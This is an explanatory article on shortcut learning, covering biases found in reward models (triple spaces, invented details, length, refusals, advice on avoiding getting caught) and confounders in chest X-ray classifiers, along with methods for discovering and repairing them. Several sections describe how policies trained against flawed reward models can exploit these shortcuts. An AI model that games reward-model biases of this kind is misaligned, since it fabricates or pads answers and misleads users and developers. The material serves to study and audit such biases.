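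The models' word scores differed more than their similar benchmark results would suggest. Of two models from the same developer, one ranked "love" and "wonder" near the top and words for violence at the bottom, while the other ranked "freedom" first and mostly fragments of computer code at the bottom. The second model gave "homosexuals" the second-lowest score in its vocabulary.

Most words are poor answers to the question and would be expected to score low, but thousands of equally irrelevant words scored higher than these. The team suggests that training data meant to discourage harmful answers mention such groups mostly in rejected answers, which would make the words themselves a shortcut for detecting harm. They did not check whether the training data show this pattern.

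Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. Positive words are more common in English, so the team adjusted for how positive each word was. The effect then remained clear in five of the ten models when they asked for the greatest thing ever, and in eight when they asked for the worst. They suspect it comes from the underlying language models, which learned to predict common words before being trained to judge answers. Some replies, including "depends" and "impossible", scored well as both the best and the worst thing, so a noncommittal word can apparently earn reward whatever the question.

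Reward models rarely see one-word answers in training, and their scores for code fragments may be irrelevant to ordinary use. The team reports similar biases in longer sequences, which they found with a search algorithm because there are too many combinations to try them all. A Llama 3 vocabulary allows about 16 billion two-token answers alone. A single token also can't be long or contain a list, so the exhaustive search can't test the surface features that cause the most trouble in full answers.

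## How are shortcuts found that nobody suspected?

Most of the tests described so far require researchers to suspect a particular feature already. To build a counterfactual pair, a researcher has to know which feature to edit. Subgroup testing needs labels for the subgroup, and a linear probe needs examples with and without the feature. Researchers could test for a preference for long answers because people had already complained about them. A few methods can identify candidate features without this prior suspicion. The pattern search by Ravuru and Srivastava, for instance, found several known biases in RewardBench 2 without instructions to look for them, though it examined only the dataset, not a reward model.

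### What people noticed by looking

In radiology, people mostly found unsuspected cues by looking through images and errors. A radiologist going through a detector's mistakes noticed how many of the missed patients had no chest drain. Zech and colleagues discovered only by browsing the images that two departments used different makes of X-ray machine. *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (Oakden-Rayner, 2019) describes a review of about 700 images, from two public collections totalling about 153,000, to check the labels and look for other subtle problems. If a cue appears in one image in a thousand, a sample of 700 has only an even chance of containing it, and a reader would need to see it several times to recognise a pattern.

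The person looking must also have the medical knowledge to recognise what shouldn't matter, and even specialists can't see some cues. Achara and colleagues cite their earlier finding that classifiers diagnosing Alzheimer's disease from brain scans relied on the patient's sex and race. The team could find nothing in the scans that a person would recognise as the cue.

A preference for a particular word shows up only across many answers, even though every word of each answer is visible. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case that took months to trace. After the release of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation, and OpenAI started checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for the check to include them. It showed that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%.

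The increase did not look alarming until GPT-5.4, when it became much larger. OpenAI then found that the "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose, produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. Those shares imply that goblins were nearly 80 times as frequent per response with that personality as without it. OpenAI also compared answers to the same training task with and without the creature words. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored answers with creatures higher in 76.2% of datasets. The answers did not differ only in those words, so the ones with creatures may also have been more playful in general, which the reward was meant to encourage. The comparison was easy once someone suspected the words, but by then GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it had the same habit.

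### A language model as the person looking

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, used a language model to look for shortcuts. They took 1,152 X-rays from the Stanford dataset, chosen so that every patient with a pneumothorax had a drain and nobody else did. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations of an existing X-ray network into 12,288 features, and kept the 120 that best separated patients with a pneumothorax from those without. Claude Opus 5.5, which had no drain labels, then described what each feature highlighted and scored how likely it was to be a spurious cue. The 38 features that scored 8 or more out of 10 included ones for drains, ECG leads, text printed on the image and the image border.

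The team then trained classifiers to avoid relying on these features. Accuracy for the worst-served group was 33.3% with ordinary training and 56.0% with training on balanced data. Several versions of the team's method matched or beat 56.0%. Each group had only 25 test patients, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by four percentage points.

This was an easy case. The drain predicted the disease perfectly in the training images, so features for drains were almost certain to be among the 120. The language model also had instructions to look for medical equipment and anything else that was not evidence of a pneumothorax. Still, the experiment suggests that a language model can supply some of the medical knowledge that error auditing requires.

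### Proposing suspects and testing them

Wang and colleagues used language models in a similar way to search for biases in the Llama-based Skywork model. Their method needs only the reward model's scores, not its activations. They define a bias as an attribute that the reward model likes and an LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dislikes. For an attribute *A*, the two conditions are

$$R(A) = \text{average of } \big[r(\text{with } A) - r(\text{without } A)\big] > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad J(A) < 0.5,$$

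where *J*(*A*) is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the version with the attribute, counting ties as half. The search has five steps:

1. **Prompts.** The team wrote 20 topics, such as Python debugging and requests to confirm a conspiracy theory, and language models generated prompts for each.
2. **Proposals.** Six open models answered the prompts. A language model read several answers to one prompt, ordered by reward, and proposed features that set the high-scoring ones apart. The team reversed the scores it saw, so that it was looking for features of apparently bad answers, and did not mention reward models, in case it simply listed the biases it already knew about.
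3. **Tests.** GPT-5 mini rewrote answers to add each attribute. The reward model and the judge then compared the versions with and without it.
4. **Selection and variation.** The search kept the attributes with the best combinations of high reward and low approval from the judge, and a language model wrote four variations of each. Steps 3 and 4 ran five times, covering 320 attributes per topic.
5. **Validation.** The team retested the survivors on new prompts, with rewriting models from three companies. They then removed duplicates and anything that people would not mind.

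This left 17 candidates from seven of the 20 topics. On a final set of unseen prompts, 10 were statistically significant for both the reward model and the judge. The table shows five of these and, in the last row, one that failed. Each cell gives the results for rewrites by GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, in that order.

| Attribute (topic) | Change in reward | Judge prefers it |
|---|---|---|
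| Triple spaces between words (political opinions) | 1.27, 1.20, 1.00 | 2%, 2%, 2% |
| Quotation from a named official, with no source (made-up events) | 1.29, 1.24, 1.10 | 18%, 14%, 8% |
| Claim to learn continuously (the model's own consciousness) | 0.84, 0.95, 0.57 | 12%, 11%, 12% |
| Suggestion to see a mental health professional if distressed (conspiracy theories) | 2.80, 3.20, 2.46 | 21%, 26%, 17% |
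| Common mistakes that lead to getting caught (unethical behaviour) | 1.87, 1.57, 0.12 | 23%, 57%, 21% |
| Long bullet points (ideas for TikTok videos) | 6.37, 0.27, 0.99 | 33%, 18%, 27% |

The last row shows why the team used several rewriters. The search had tested attributes only on GPT-5 mini's rewrites, so it could favour attributes that worked because of how that model edits text. Long bullet points raised the reward by more than six points when GPT-5 mini added them and hardly at all when Claude Haiku did.

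The same problem may affect two of the 10 successes. An attribute passed if at least two rewriters showed the effect, but the team checked the reward model and the judge separately, so a different pair of rewriters could satisfy each check. For the advice about getting caught, the reward clearly rose with GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku, while the judge rated the result worse with GPT-5 mini and Grok. Only GPT-5 mini clearly met both conditions. The same is true of encouraging believers in a conspiracy theory to gather evidence.

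Wang and colleagues define a counterfactual pair as two rewrites of one answer, one with the attribute and one without. In their search, however, they saved money by using the original answer as the version without the attribute, since it usually lacked the attribute already. Any unintended improvement by the rewriter therefore counts towards the attribute, which is another reason for caution. The published examples also include many originals that are bare refusals, such as "I can't help with that." Adding a sentence about mental health support makes such an answer several times longer, and the reward model might give it a higher score after almost any addition. Adding a neutral sentence of the same length would have tested this.

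### How the search reached triple spaces

Triple spaces add no words, so they avoid the problem with short refusals, and probably no reader would want them. None of the sampled answers had them. The search started from a single answer with a typo and reached them through three rounds of variation.

| Round | Attribute | Change in reward | Judge prefers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typographical errors | −0.40 | 6% |
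| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | Extra spacing between words | 0.91 | 22% |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | 0.41 | 3% |

The first two attributes lowered the reward, as they should. The search probably kept them because the judge rated them so poorly. If it had kept only attributes that raised the reward, it would have dropped them and might never have tried spacing.

Wang and colleagues then tested triple spaces on all 20 topics. The spaces raised the reward by 2.37 points for prompts about conspiracy theories and 2.31 for questions about the model's consciousness, but lowered it by 2.34 for explanations of science and 3.68 for workplace emails. The average over the 20 topics was 0.07, so someone testing a broad mixture of prompts could easily have concluded that spacing doesn't affect the reward. The team cautions that a language model may never write triple spaces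 during training, so this bias may do no harm in practice.

The team suspected that the unsourced quotations were one example of a broader preference, so they wrote a more general attribute by hand, which was to add specific but false details about an event that never happened. This raised the reward by 2.52 points on average. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gives the invented version a 93% chance of being preferred, but the judge preferred it in only 16% of pairs. The search had found one example of the preference, and a person had to recognise the general problem.

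### What the search can miss

To estimate how often the proposal step overlooks a bias, the team added a known one to an ordinary reward model: a bonus for an opening such as "Certainly", for section headings, or for lists. They also added random noise, then checked whether the language model proposed the rewarded feature. It often did, even when the noise almost hid the bonus.

This result is less reassuring than it sounds. Wang and colleagues point out that the language model was evidently not relying only on the scores. All three features are well-known biases, so the model may have proposed them because they are common differences between answers, or because its training data described them. Planting an obscure preference would have been a harder test. Success was also highest when some of the sampled answers had the feature and others did not. The exact rates are very uncertain because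 each condition had only ten attempts.

Variation can find features that are absent from the sampled answers, as it did with triple spaces. When the team compared versions that each used 320 attributes, five rounds of variation gave the best results and a single large batch gave the worst, but the team ran each version only once.

The method finds disagreements between the reward model and the judge, so it discards any feature that both favour, however long the search runs. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that LLM judges favoured sycophantic answers much more than people did. With a judge like that, the search would discard a reward model's preference for sycophancy. Wang and colleagues expect the choice of judge to matter little because the biases they found are plainly undesirable to people. But that argument doesn't cover biases that the search discarded because the judge shared them.

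### Looking for suspects in the training data

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, searched the preference pairs themselves. Their method turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises its meaning, and subtracts one answer's embedding from the other's. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the difference as 32 features, of which about four are active for any one pair. GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes how the answers differ. A smaller model then applies that description to 300 other pairs, and the team drops the feature if the results don't correlate with the feature's actual values for those pairs.

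Only then does the method use the annotators' choices. It estimates how well each feature predicts them with

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta z + \gamma \ell),$$

where *z* is the strength of the feature and *ℓ* is the difference in length. A large β means that the feature predicts the choice even between answers of equal length. Because the first steps need no labels, developers can also use them to see how their answers differ before paying anyone to compare them.

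The team applied the method to seven datasets: LMArena, Community Alignment, HH-RLHF, PRISM, Reddit, PKU-SafeRLHF and the Tulu 3 mixture. They tried to remove questions with objectively correct answers, since embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is right. On average, the features predicted the annotators' choices with an AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the same data. The team calculated that the features account for 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing. The remaining third could include shortcuts as well as legitimate differences in content.

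The strongest preference in LMArena, where the public votes on chatbot answers, was against refusals, which were 31 percentage points less likely to win. On inspection, most of the refusals were correct and the winning answers were often unsafe. In HH-RLHF, annotators preferred answers that refused violent or illegal requests, so a developer who mixes the two datasets trains the reward model on contradictory preferences. HH-RLHF annotators also disfavoured expressions of uncertainty and deflections, by 14 points.

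In Community Alignment, emphasising environmental sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 points, an effect few people would have thought to test for. Hostility to the subject is an unlikely explanation, because three-quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. The examples suggested that sustainability wasn't relevant to most of the prompts. A reward model could learn the shortcut of penalising the subject everywhere, including in answers to people who asked about it.

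The features seem to reflect what annotators cared about. Some Community Alignment annotators had explained their choices, and 60.4% of those explanations matched at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features chosen at random. But Movva and colleagues note that a feature may only correlate with annotators' choices. The size of a preference in the data is also a poor guide to its size in the reward model. In the 2023 experiments on length, a slight imbalance in the labels became a strong preference in the model.

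For refusals, the team did test the link to the reward model. They reversed the labels on the 1,000 LMArena pairs where the feature was strongest and trained a reward model on the modified data. This raised accuracy on the Safety subset of RewardBench 2 from 8.9% to 46.2% and barely changed accuracy elsewhere. The original labels on those pairs had evidently taught the reward model to penalise refusals. But the Safety subset has no harmless prompts like those in RM-Bench, so a reward model that favoured every refusal would also score higher on it.

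### Writing the reward model's preferences as a rubric

*Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes ARGO, a method developed at OpenAI that trains a language model to write a rubric, a set of grading criteria in ordinary language, that reproduces a reward model's choices. In each round, the language model writes several rubrics. An LLM judge uses each one to compare pairs of answers, and the rubric scores well if the judge's probabilities are close to the reward model's. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write high-scoring rubrics more often, and feedback on earlier attempts goes into the next prompt.

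The team studied two reward models, one trained on the preferences of people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users and the other on those of experts who knew OpenAI's policies well. A top-scoring rubric for the first model listed concrete output, such as code, lists and names, second among its criteria and accuracy fourth. Concrete output was "highly valued" even with "minor inaccuracies". The rubric also listed a preference for accepting the user's premise and a likely penalty for refusing to guess. The rubric for the experts' model penalised invented details. Some of the difference may come from the data, because the two groups also saw different prompts and answers.

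The rubric for a third reward model, trained on people's judgements of how web pages looked, gave most weight to content, layout and typography. In one example, the reward model preferred a page with broken buttons because its layout was better. This preference was consistent with the training data, since the raters had been comparing appearance. Developers can see from the rubric that they need another test for whether the buttons work.

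On held-out pairs from the ordinary users' data, the rubrics agreed with the reward model about 76% of the time. This is enough to capture broad preferences, but a rare shortcut has little effect on agreement. Suppose a reward model's preference for triple spaces decides 1% of pairs, and a rubric that doesn't mention spacing matches its choice on half of those by chance. Adding a line about spacing would then raise agreement to 76.5% at most. On a test of 1,000 pairs, the standard error of the agreement rate is about 1.35 points. Comparing both rubrics on the same pairs removes some of that noise, but rewording any other line could also change agreement by half a point. Training therefore does little to favor a rubric that includes the line about spacing, and dozens of shortcuts of this size could go undetected among the 24% of pairs on which the rubric and the reward model disagree. Sodhi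 and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that one rubric for a whole domain can be too coarse when preferences vary within it.

Another way to find unsuspected shortcuts is to look for rewards that the objectives found so far don't explain. Obj-Disco, the method introduced in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026), does this. It examines answers from versions of a language model saved during training and proposes an objective that might explain their rewards. It then looks for another objective in the answers whose rewards are still poorly explained. The team tried it on a reward model designed to promote helpfulness. In 20 of 34 trials, it produced an objective that an LLM judge flagged as misaligned, such as "increase permissiveness in discussing illegal or unethical acts". A simpler method, which showed a language model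 a random sample of the answers and asked it for objectives, never produced one that was flagged.

In the one trial shown in detail, the permissiveness objective had a weight of 0.08, the smallest of three, which fits the idea that minor preferences are the easiest to overlook. The result also implies that a single run is a weak audit, since it has a 41% chance of flagging nothing. If trials are independent, using three runs lowers that chance to 7%. Nobody had planted the permissiveness, so the trials measure how often the method flags it but can't show how often the flag is correct.

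### From a suspicion to a finding

The three main methods start from different material, so each can find things that the others would miss.

| Method | What it needs | What it can miss | How the team confirmed its findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary search (Wang and colleagues) | A reward model that will score new answers, rewriting models and a judge | Features the judge also likes; topics nobody listed | Edited answers to new prompts, with three rewriters |
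| Features of preference data (Movva and colleagues) | Labelled preference pairs, but no reward model | Factual errors and probably spacing, which embeddings capture poorly; preferences that arise during training | Predictions on held-out pairs; reversed labels for one feature |
| Learned rubric (Sodhi and colleagues) | A reward model's scores on many pairs, a judge and a reinforcement-learning run | Rare features and those limited to a few kinds of prompt | Agreement on held-out pairs |

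Of the three, only the evolutionary search tests each suspected shortcut by editing answers. This matters because an explanation can predict a reward model's choice without naming its cause. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained language models to explain why a reward model had scored one answer above another, then tested each explanation with two edits. Adding the named behaviour to the lower-scoring answer should raise its reward, and removing it from the higher-scoring answer should lower its reward. Across three reward models, the best-trained explainers passed both tests only 38% to 48% of the time, yet a judge using an explanation could pick the answer the reward model had preferred 82% to 92% of the time. Some of the failures may be due to imperfect edits.

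ARGO's rubrics face the same difficulty, because agreement on held-out pairs measures only how well they predict preferences. The line about minor inaccuracies therefore points to a plausible shortcut that still needs testing. One test would pair a concrete answer containing a small error with a vaguer correct answer, then fix the error and measure how much the reward changes. The Skywork model's preference for invented details makes the shortcut more plausible, though that is a different reward model.

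He and colleagues also applied their method to 50 pairs scored by a reward model built on Mistral 7B, and filtered the explanations with the same kind of edits. They found six suspected shortcuts. Five were padding, polished wording, repeating the user's own details, straying into related topics and sounding decisive. The sixth was a precise statement of uncertainty, such as "roughly 80–90% confidence", which is surprising given how heavily other reward models penalise "I'm not entirely sure". An edit can show that the figure raises the reward, but it should do so only if such answers are right 80% to 90% of the time.

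## When is a correlated feature legitimate evidence and not a shortcut?

Once researchers know that a model responds to a feature, someone still has to decide whether it should. The decision is easy for the metal token on an X-ray but harder for the patient's age. Many diseases become more common with age, so a model that uses it may be using real evidence.

Suppose that 30% of a hospital's older patients and 10% of its younger ones have fluid around the lungs, and that a faint shadow on the X-ray is three times as common in patients with fluid as in patients without it. For an older patient with this shadow, the odds of fluid are 3/7 × 3, or about 1.29, which is a probability of 56%. For a younger patient with the same shadow, the odds are 1/9 × 3, or about 0.33, which is a probability of 25%. Both probabilities are correct, but if the hospital flags only patients above 50%, it will catch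 the older patients who have fluid and a faint shadow and miss the younger ones.

A detector that ignored age would give both patients a probability of 43%, so the hospital would miss every such case. The gap between the groups would disappear, but no younger patient would be better off. So when an attribute really is related to the disease, a performance gap is weak evidence of a shortcut, and removing the attribute can harm one group without helping the other.

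*Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) divides the effect of age on a model into a biological part, which may improve the diagnosis, and a shortcut, which may do harm. The paper counts an effect as a shortcut if it makes the model less fair without considerably improving its performance, and the user decides what counts as considerable. Under this definition, even a real correlation can produce a shortcut. Breast cancer is more common in women, but a model that gives sex too much weight will miss it in men.

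### Turning age up and down

Their test, called ShorT, compares many versions of a model that differ in how strongly they encode the attribute. The study's preprint, *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2022), describes the procedure in detail:

1. Build a network with a shared body and two outputs, one for the diagnosis and one for the patient's age.
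2. Train it on both tasks, but multiply the training signal from the age output by a chosen factor. A positive factor makes the shared body encode age more strongly, a negative one pushes age out, and zero gives an ordinary diagnostic model.
3. Freeze the shared body and train a new linear layer to predict age from it. A smaller error means that the model encodes age more strongly.
4. Measure the model's AUC and how much its error rates change with age.
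5. Repeat this for 25 factors with five random seeds each, and calculate the rank correlation between age encoding and the fairness gap across the 125 models.

For the gap in step 4, the team fitted two logistic regressions of the model's yes-or-no output on age, one for patients with the disease and one for patients without it. If the slopes are $b_1$ and $b_0$, the gap, which they call separation, is

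$$s = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(|b_1| + |b_0|\big).$$

The ordinary X-ray models had separations of 0.01 to 0.02. The team describes this as an 11% to 22% difference in performance per decade of life, but these percentages are changes in the odds. If a detector catches 80% of cases at one age, a 22% rise in the odds means it catches 83% at an age ten years older.

The main experiment used NIH images and the label for fluid around the lungs. Patients with fluid were 51.3 years old on average, and those without it were 48.2. The team also made a skewed dataset with a difference of 11.2 years and a balanced one with roughly matching ages. Two other experiments tested race in a detector of enlarged hearts and age in a classifier of skin conditions, where patients with acne were 18.6 years younger on average than the rest. In the table, a positive correlation means that models encoding the attribute more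 strongly had a larger gap.

| Diagnosis and data | Attribute | Correlation | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid, original NIH data | Age | 0.22 | 0.016 |
| Fluid, skewed data | Age | 0.67 | < 0.001 |
| Fluid, balanced data | Age | −0.12 | 0.22 |
| Enlarged heart, Stanford data | Race | 0.47 | < 0.001 |
| Acne, skin images | Age | 0.18 | 0.075 |

The first three rows are good evidence that the test works, because the correlation rises and falls with the cause the team manipulated. Measuring only how strongly a model encodes age would have been misleading. Among models whose age estimates were off by about nine years on average, the average separation was 0.0016 for those trained on balanced data and 0.0384 for those trained on skewed data.

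The acne result is less convincing. The classifier missed acne more often in older patients, and Brown and colleagues conclude that a shortcut doesn't appear to be the reason. But the correlation of 0.18 is almost as large as the 0.22 they count as evidence of a shortcut for fluid, and the P value depends partly on how many models the team trained. Explanations other than a shortcut are still plausible, since a condition can look different in older people or be labeled less accurately.

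ShorT also can't settle whether a use of age is legitimate. In the hospital example, making the model encode less age would shrink the gap between the groups, so ShorT would find the same correlation it finds for a shortcut. Only the loss of accuracy would show that age carried real information. The team kept every model with an AUC of at least 0.8, a low threshold that they call arbitrary, although the ordinary models averaged 0.882. On the original NIH data, models that encoded less age were slightly fairer but also less accurate, so whether age was a shortcut there depends on how much accuracy the user is willing to give up. For race and enlarged hearts, the choice was easier because some models were fairer than the ordinary one and just as accurate.

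The test also requires a record of each patient's age or race, a fairness measure that suits the task, and models that vary widely in how strongly they encode that attribute. Brown and colleagues note that the test detects whether a shortcut is present in a training setup but does not measure how strong it is.

### Race, and fairness at a new hospital

Radiologists generally believed that an X-ray does not reveal a patient's race. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks on three large collections of chest X-rays to predict whether patients had described themselves as Asian, Black or White. The networks achieved AUCs between 0.91 and 0.99 on X-rays from hospitals not used in training.

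The team could not find the cue that the networks used to recognise race. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, the patients' diagnoses with at most 0.61, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build with 0.65. One-ninth of the image was usually enough to match the performance of the whole. The networks still recognised race in images so heavily filtered that the team's radiologists couldn't tell they were X-rays. A developer therefore has nothing obvious to crop out, and the team recommends checking a model's results for each group instead of trying to stop the model from detecting race. The study did not measure any new performance gaps, so it shows only that the information is available to a diagnostic model.

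For *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on X-rays from Boston, covering four labels, four attributes (age, race, sex, and sex combined with race) and six training methods. Among models for the same task, those that encoded an attribute more strongly tended to have larger gaps in error rates between groups. The correlation was 0.82 for age in models that identify normal X-rays, 0.71 for race in those that detect fluid and 0.59 for sex in those that detect pneumothorax.

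This is compatible with the finding that models encoding age equally well can differ greatly in fairness, because the two studies made different comparisons. Yang and colleagues compared models trained on the same data, while Brown and colleagues used two datasets in which age and disease were related to different degrees. How strongly models encode age may help rank the fairness of models trained on the same data, but it can't show how unfair a particular model is.

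Several training methods closed the gaps at the original hospital. The ordinary models' miss rates for enlarged hearts differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100, and the best corrected models removed this difference while keeping a similar AUC. But for the label that marks an X-ray as normal, fairer models' calibration differed more between groups. Fairness and calibration conflict in the hospital example because a detector that treats a faint shadow alike in both age groups must give at least one group a probability that doesn't match its real risk.

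Fairness also transferred poorly to other hospitals. In five of 16 combinations of label and attribute, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in three more, fairness in Boston was only weakly related to fairness elsewhere. At Stanford, where it was trained, one model misclassified sick men and sick women as healthy at almost the same rate. In Boston, that rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men. Choosing the model that encoded the least demographic information gave smaller fairness gaps at new hospitals, on average, than choosing the model with the smallest gap at the original hospital.

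That result favours removing demographic information, but removal can affect groups differently. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) erased the sex, race and age information that a linear classifier could extract from the features of two existing image networks. They then trained new classifiers on data from Stanford patients. With one network, sick patients under 40 were originally 16.7 percentage points more likely to be classified as healthy than sick patients in the largest age group. Erasure cut this gap to 5.4 points. But sick patients aged 80 and over went from being 2.7 points less likely than the largest group to be classified as healthy to 3.5 points more likely. Average AUC fell by about 0.02. With the other network, the gap for patients under 40 fell only from 13.6 to 10.1 points.

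These figures come from three training runs. They don't isolate the effect of age, because the team erased all three attributes together. A gap can also shrink because the comparison group does worse. *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* (2023) argues more generally that forcing a model to ignore demographics is likely to harm its performance for every group without guaranteeing equal treatment.

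Yang and colleagues suggest that a model's reliance on an attribute should match the attribute's true causal effect on the disease. This is sensible, but that effect can be hard to determine. Race, for instance, may affect health through income or living conditions, and its effect may vary between places and over time. Yang and colleagues therefore leave the decision about using such attributes to whoever deploys the model.

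### Longer answers often contain more

Length in a reward model, like age in a detector, is hard to classify as a shortcut, because the extra words may contain something the reader needs. Bharadwaj and colleagues' human baselines showed whether people agreed with a preference, but not why they preferred the longer answer.

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, try to separate the reasons. They assume that the quality of an answer *z* to a prompt *x* has two parts:

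$$Q(z \mid x) \propto D(z \mid x) + H(z \mid x).$$

Desirability (*D*) includes correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language, and doesn't depend on length. Information mass (*H*) is the amount of information in the answer. It is estimated with a measure of entropy and tends to grow with length.

GPT-4 wrote answers under different instructions, then judged each one against an answer it had written without special instructions. Answers that repeated the original text three times won less than half of their comparisons with the original, and answers padded with broad, unrelated details also lost. The judge was evidently not choosing the longer answer regardless of content. But repetition is easy to notice and makes an answer worse in other ways, so the judge could still have slightly favored length.

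The team then asked for concise or detailed answers and had people judge them as well. They also repeated the comparisons with reference answers in the same length range, such as 200 to 400 words. The table shows how often the new answer won.

| Instruction | People | GPT-4 | People, lengths matched | GPT-4, lengths matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
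| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

People chose the concise answers even less often than GPT-4 did. Matching the lengths moved every figure towards 50%, so people's choices also depended on length or on the information that came with it. The experiment doesn't separate the two, and the length bands are wide enough that a concise answer could still be compared with a much longer one.

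An existing correction uses regression to remove the effect of length from a judge's win rates. It gave the concise answers a win rate of 35.2%, compared with 10.8% from human raters, and Hu and colleagues treat this gap as a fault in the correction. They are right only if the human raters are the standard. If the raters themselves overvalue length, the corrected figure could be closer to the answers' true quality.

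The same doubt applies to Hu and colleagues' test of ten reward models. Of three kinds of answer, all ten models scored the detailed ones highest on average and the concise ones lowest, which the team calls length bias. But the detailed answers also contained more information, and people ranked the three kinds in the same order. Information mass also doesn't measure whether the information is true or useful. In one example, the prompt asked only whether a tweet was offensive, and GPT-4 chose a long discussion while people chose a shorter answer.

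### What should a reward model agree with?

If a radiologist and a classifier disagree about a suspicious spot in the lung, a biopsy can often show which is right. The pathologist examines tissue, so a token or a tube on the film can't influence the result. A follow-up scan is less independent, but it still provides new evidence about the patient. A person comparing two answers sees the same headings, length and tone that the reward model responds to, and may make the same mistake. In a study by Hosking and colleagues, for example, crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive answers. Adding raters averages out random disagreement but leaves any bias they all share.

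Groups of raters also differ. Movva and colleagues found opposite preferences about refusals in two datasets. A larger sample from either group would not show which group's preferences a reward model should follow.

Human labels would also make it hard to apply Brown and colleagues' definition to length. Singhal and colleagues' reward model was barely better than guessing once they had balanced its training data by length. If performance means agreement with held-out human labels, length improved it considerably and so looks legitimate. But those labels came from the same annotators as the training data, so length would look just as useful if the annotators had simply liked padding.

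A developer could use at least three standards instead of ordinary preference labels: agreement with careful human judges, correctness with style held fixed, and the developer's own written intention. Suppose someone asks how to reset a router. One answer explains the steps correctly in two sentences, and the other gives the same steps as a numbered list. The reward model scores the list one point higher, which under the Bradley–Terry formula means a 73% chance that the list is preferred. The developer is building a voice assistant, and its written instructions say to avoid lists because users will hear the answers read aloud.

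| Standard | Effect the list should have on the score |
|---|---|
| Careful judges who read both answers on a screen, 73% of whom prefer the list | Raise it by one point |
| Correctness with style held fixed | None, since both answers are correct |
| The developer's written intention | Lower it |

The one-point bonus is therefore exactly right by the first standard, unsupported by the second, and in the wrong direction by the third. No one standard is best for every purpose.

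Careful judges can assess clarity and tone, which no program can check. They need enough time and expertise to verify the content, and they should know how people will use the answer. In the example, judges who listened to the answers might well have preferred the prose. Even careful judges can share a bias, and their verdict depends on who they are.

Correctness is the closest equivalent to a biopsy, because a calculation or a reliable source can establish it without anyone judging the style. If the answers being compared match in style, a reward model can't pass the test by preferring the longer one. But this standard covers only questions with checkable answers. It helps in judging the value of a hedge, but not the value of a list, or of clarity when both answers are correct.

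A written intention can settle questions of taste that the other two leave open, and it can include facts about the product that raters don't know. Writing it before testing also stops a developer from excusing whatever preference the reward model turns out to have. But an instruction such as "be thorough" could justify a response of almost any length, and even a clear instruction may be a poor guide to what users need.

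Developers can combine the three standards. The written intention determines which style preferences are acceptable, careful judges estimate how strong those preferences should be, and correctness limits them. If the numbered list named the wrong button to hold down, it should score below the correct prose answer by any of the three standards, provided the judges checked the steps. A reward model that still scored the list higher would be relying on a shortcut, whatever the developer had decided about lists.

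## What happens when one shortcut is removed and a language model is trained on the result?

Removing an unwanted shortcut from an image classifier can work well, although the classifier sometimes starts relying on another cue. Removing one from a reward model carries a further risk, because a policy is then trained against the repaired model and can exploit any remaining faults.

### Repairing an image classifier

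Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, studied patients admitted to a Michigan hospital with acute respiratory failure. They skewed the training data so that heart failure was much more common in patients aged 63 and over, then tested on patients among whom age and heart failure were not linked. A network trained normally had an AUC of 0.66, and their fix raised it to 0.84.

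To repair the model, the team first trained the whole network to detect pneumonia, using data without the skew. They then froze everything except the last layer and trained that layer to detect heart failure on the skewed data. The early layers had already learned to detect features such as fluid in the lungs, and the skewed data could no longer change them. The method doesn't require knowing how skewed the data are, but it does require a related task that is free of the shortcut. The team was surprised that the last layer could learn the disease without also learning the bias. This may not always work, since networks often encode a patient's age without being trained to do so. The 95% intervals also overlap slightly (0.54–0.77 and 0.73–0.92).

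Müller and Berens compared several repairs on Stanford X-rays. In 95% of their training images, the patient's sex matched the label for fluid around the lungs, and one of their tests reversed this pattern. Most of the repairs used feature disentanglement. The network reduces each image to four numbers and uses two to predict the disease and the other two to predict sex. Training penalizes statistical dependence between the two pairs, and the methods differ in how they measure it. Rebalancing, a simpler repair, shows the network the rare combinations of sex and disease more often. The last column below shows how accurately a simple classifier could recover the patient's sex from the two disease numbers, where 50% is guessing.

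| Repair | AUC, ordinary test | AUC, pattern reversed | Sex recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 76% |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% |
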